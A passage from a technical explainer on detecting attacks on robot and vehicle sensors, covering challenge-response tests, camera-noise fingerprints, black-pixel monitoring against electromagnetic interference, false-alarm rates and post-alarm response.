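Another way to test a sensor is to change something at an unpredictable moment and check whether its data changes accordingly. PyCRA, a method that Yasser Shoukry and colleagues published in 2015, does this for sensors that send out a signal and measure its return, by switching the signal off at random moments. A lidar that has stopped firing should detect no echoes, so any pulses it still receives must come from another source.

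An attacker outside the sensor cannot predict the pauses and needs time to react to them. Faster equipment could shorten that delay, so the sensor has to look for the false signal almost immediately.

Malicious firmware inside the lidar can evade this challenge much more easily. It may control when the laser switches off, and if it doesn't, it can detect the pause from the missing echoes. It can then report an empty scan until the challenge ends and go back to falsifying data. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mentions related methods that put a secret pattern, or *watermark*, into the sensor's signal. If the firmware itself adds the watermark, it could add it to false data too.

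Moving the challenge outside the sensor makes some forgeries harder. A separate controller on the delivery robot could switch a lamp on or off at random for each of ten camera frames. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns, so an old recording has about a 0.1% chance of matching the current one. The lamp would need to be bright enough to be visible in the frames in daylight.

An implant that edits live frames can still pass the lamp test, because those frames already contain the real flashes. It only has to adjust the brightness of the region it repaints to match the flashes, such as a patch of pavement painted over a pedestrian. The test is therefore useful against frozen or repeated video but weak against a careful edit.

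### Camera-noise fingerprints

For the camera fingerprint described earlier as a check on selfies, a simple model of one pixel is:

recorded brightness = true brightness × (1 + k) + random noise

The value k differs from pixel to pixel but hardly changes over time. If k is 0.01, the pixel records a true brightness of 200 as 202. Random noise of four levels would hide this difference in a single frame, but averaging 100 frames of a uniform surface reduces the noise to 0.4 levels, which makes the pattern measurable. Software can then test whether a new image contains the same pattern. Testing each region separately may also reveal an object that someone pasted in from another camera's picture.

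Firmware in the camera has access to every frame, so it can also estimate k for each pixel and multiply the pixels of an inserted object by 1 + k. Frames replayed from the same camera already carry the right fingerprint. The check can therefore help to expose a substitute camera, but it gives little evidence of what the genuine camera's firmware has done.

### Monitoring pixels that receive no light

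Many image sensors have *optically black pixels*, ordinary light-sensitive cells under an opaque cover. Cameras use them to measure the signal the sensor produces in darkness. In September 2026 Zhang and colleagues proposed monitoring these pixels to detect electromagnetic interference. Since no light reaches them, a sudden change in their values cannot come from the scene.

Electromagnetic interference can make object detectors miss objects. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, used an antenna about 5 centimetres from a camera's cable to produce coloured bands across its images. Recall, the share of real objects that a detector finds, fell in all six detectors tested, by between less than one percentage point for Faster R-CNN and about 21 points for a small version of YOLOv5.

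The simplest form of the black-pixel check compares each value with a threshold. Let N(θ) be the probability that ordinary noise stays at or below the threshold θ. If an attack raises a black pixel by δ, it escapes notice in one row with probability N(θ − δ). If the attack affects r rows and their noise is independent, the probability of escaping in all of them is:

N(θ − δ)ʳ

With a 90% chance of escaping in each row, an attack on 50 rows would escape about 0.5% of the time.

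For their main comparison of four sensors, the researchers measured the spread of the black-pixel values in each frame. They reported the *equal error rate*, the error rate at the threshold where the false-alarm rate equals the missed-attack rate.

| Sensor | Equal error rate | False alarms per hour at 30 frames a second |
|---|---|---|
| OV5647 | 2.7% | 2,916 |
| IMX219 | 4.2% | 4,536 |
| IMX708 | 0.9% | 972 |
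| IMX378 | 1.2% | 1,296 |

The last column shows each error rate applied to every frame, without further filtering. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more attacks. The check takes about 0.14 milliseconds per frame on a Raspberry Pi.

Most commercial sensors don't give users access to their black pixels, so the researchers covered ordinary pixels to imitate them. They also chose each sensor's threshold from the measured results, so the error rates may be higher on new data. The antenna was at most 20 centimetres from the sensor, and at 20 centimetres the interference had no visible effect.

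The study assumes an attacker who cannot modify hardware, firmware or software. That assumption matters more here than the error rates, because interference disturbs covered and uncovered pixels together, while an implant can rewrite the picture without changing the covered pixels. The check would then report normal values.

Zhang and colleagues suggest running the check in the ISP's firmware or giving other software access to the black-pixel values. Malicious ISP firmware could falsely report that there was no attack. Sending the values to the host wouldn't solve this, since malicious firmware in the sensor could supply fake values with a normal amount of noise. The method therefore protects the signal only on its way out of the sensor, and a buyer needs separate evidence that the firmware in the sensor and the ISP can be trusted.

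### How many false alarms an operator can handle

A false-alarm rate that sounds low can be unworkable for video. At 0.1% per frame and 30 frames a second, the number of false alarms is:

0.001 × 30 × 3,600 = 108 per hour

A robot that stopped for each false alarm would stop every 33 seconds on average. Requiring several suspicious frames before raising an alarm sharply reduces the number of false alarms. The table's figures are calculated assuming that errors in different frames are independent and that the check flags 90% of altered frames.

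| Rule | False alarms | Earliest alarm | Chance of an alarm within five altered frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one frame | 108 per hour | 33 milliseconds | More than 99.9% |
| Three frames in a row | About one every 386 days | 100 milliseconds | 87% |
| Any three frames out of five | About one every 64 days | 100 milliseconds | 99% |

The false-alarm probability for three frames in a row is 0.001³, or one in a billion, for each starting frame. At 108,000 frames an hour, that gives 0.000108 false alarms an hour. The three-out-of-five rule allows more combinations, so it produces more false alarms but tolerates a missed frame.

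The vehicle keeps moving while the detector waits for more frames. A car at 50 km/h travels about 1.4 metres in 100 milliseconds, compared with 0.5 metres in the time of one frame. A delivery robot at 1.5 metres per second travels only 15 centimetres in 100 milliseconds, so it has time to wait for more evidence. An attacker who knows either rule can also stay below its threshold. Malware can alter two of every three frames without triggering the three-in-a-row rule, but only two of every five under the three-out-of-five rule. Whether the attack still works with unaltered frames in between depends on how the driving software tracks objects.

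Real errors are rarely independent. Low sun, for example, might cause false detections in ten consecutive frames. If all 108 false detections came in groups of ten, the three-in-a-row rule would still raise about 11 false alarms an hour. A builder should therefore measure false alarms on long recordings from different weather, places and times of day, and count runs of consecutive errors as well as individual frames.

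The same problem affects a calculation in the black-pixel study. Zhang and colleagues put the probability that an attack on the OV5647 would escape detection in 30 consecutive frames at 0.027³⁰, or about 9 in 10⁴⁸. This assumes that detection in each frame is independent of the others. Interference too weak to cross the threshold in one frame is likely to be too weak in the next as well, so the true probability could be far higher.

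### What to do after an alarm

The first response should reduce the danger while people or software find the cause. A vehicle's stopping distance is its speed v times the reaction time t, plus the braking distance:

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, a delivery robot needs about 1.4 metres to stop from 1.5 metres per second, but only about 23 centimetres from 0.5 metres per second. If the robot slowed down after the first suspicious frames and stopped only if the evidence grew, false alarms would be less disruptive.

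Stopping is also not always safe. A robot in the middle of a road crossing should finish crossing if another sensor shows a clear path, and a drone in flight still has to land. The builder should define a safe action for each situation in advance, and a controller outside the suspected computer should be able to carry it out. An attacker may try to set off alarms, so the safe action should not leave the robot stranded where someone could easily steal or open it.

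If the robot must keep moving, it needs a sensor that the same attacker is unlikely to control. A second camera with the same firmware and driver is a poor backup. A bumper or ultrasonic sensor wired directly to the brake controller gives far less information, but it might be enough for the robot to creep to the side of the pavement.

Software can sometimes replace a sensor for a short time. In *Software-based Realtime Recovery from Sensor Attacks on Robotic Vehicles*, Choi, Kate and colleagues (2020) tested a recovery method that uses a model of the vehicle to predict what an attacked sensor should be measuring. They report that it prevented crashes under attacks on several sensors in tests on six robotic vehicles, including a real quadcopter and a rover. The predictions drift over time, so if the predicted speed is wrong by 0.1 metres per second, the position is wrong by a metre after ten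 seconds. They also cannot replace a camera or lidar used to detect pedestrians, because a model of the vehicle contains no information about who is nearby.

Once the vehicle is safe, the operator should preserve evidence before restarting anything, because a restart can erase malicious code stored only in memory. Useful evidence includes recent raw frames, lidar packets, alarm records, settings files, firmware versions and, where possible, a copy of the device's memory. The robot can keep the last 30 seconds of raw video in about 2.3 GB and save it when an alarm sounds. A compromised kernel could alter these records, so the robot should send copies or hashes to another computer as it creates them.

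The operator can then restore approved firmware, along with the tuning files, calibration tables and other settings that a firmware update may leave unchanged. Attestation should confirm that the restored code is running. If the sensor does not support trustworthy attestation, replacing it is safer, preferably with a unit from a different batch or supplier. Before the robot returns to work, it should pass new preprocessing tests and accurately measure targets at known distances.

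A period without alarms after the repair is weak evidence that it worked, because an implant may stay inactive until its next trigger. If the investigation finds malicious code in a signed firmware file, the operator should take every robot with that file out of service, including those that have never raised an alarm.
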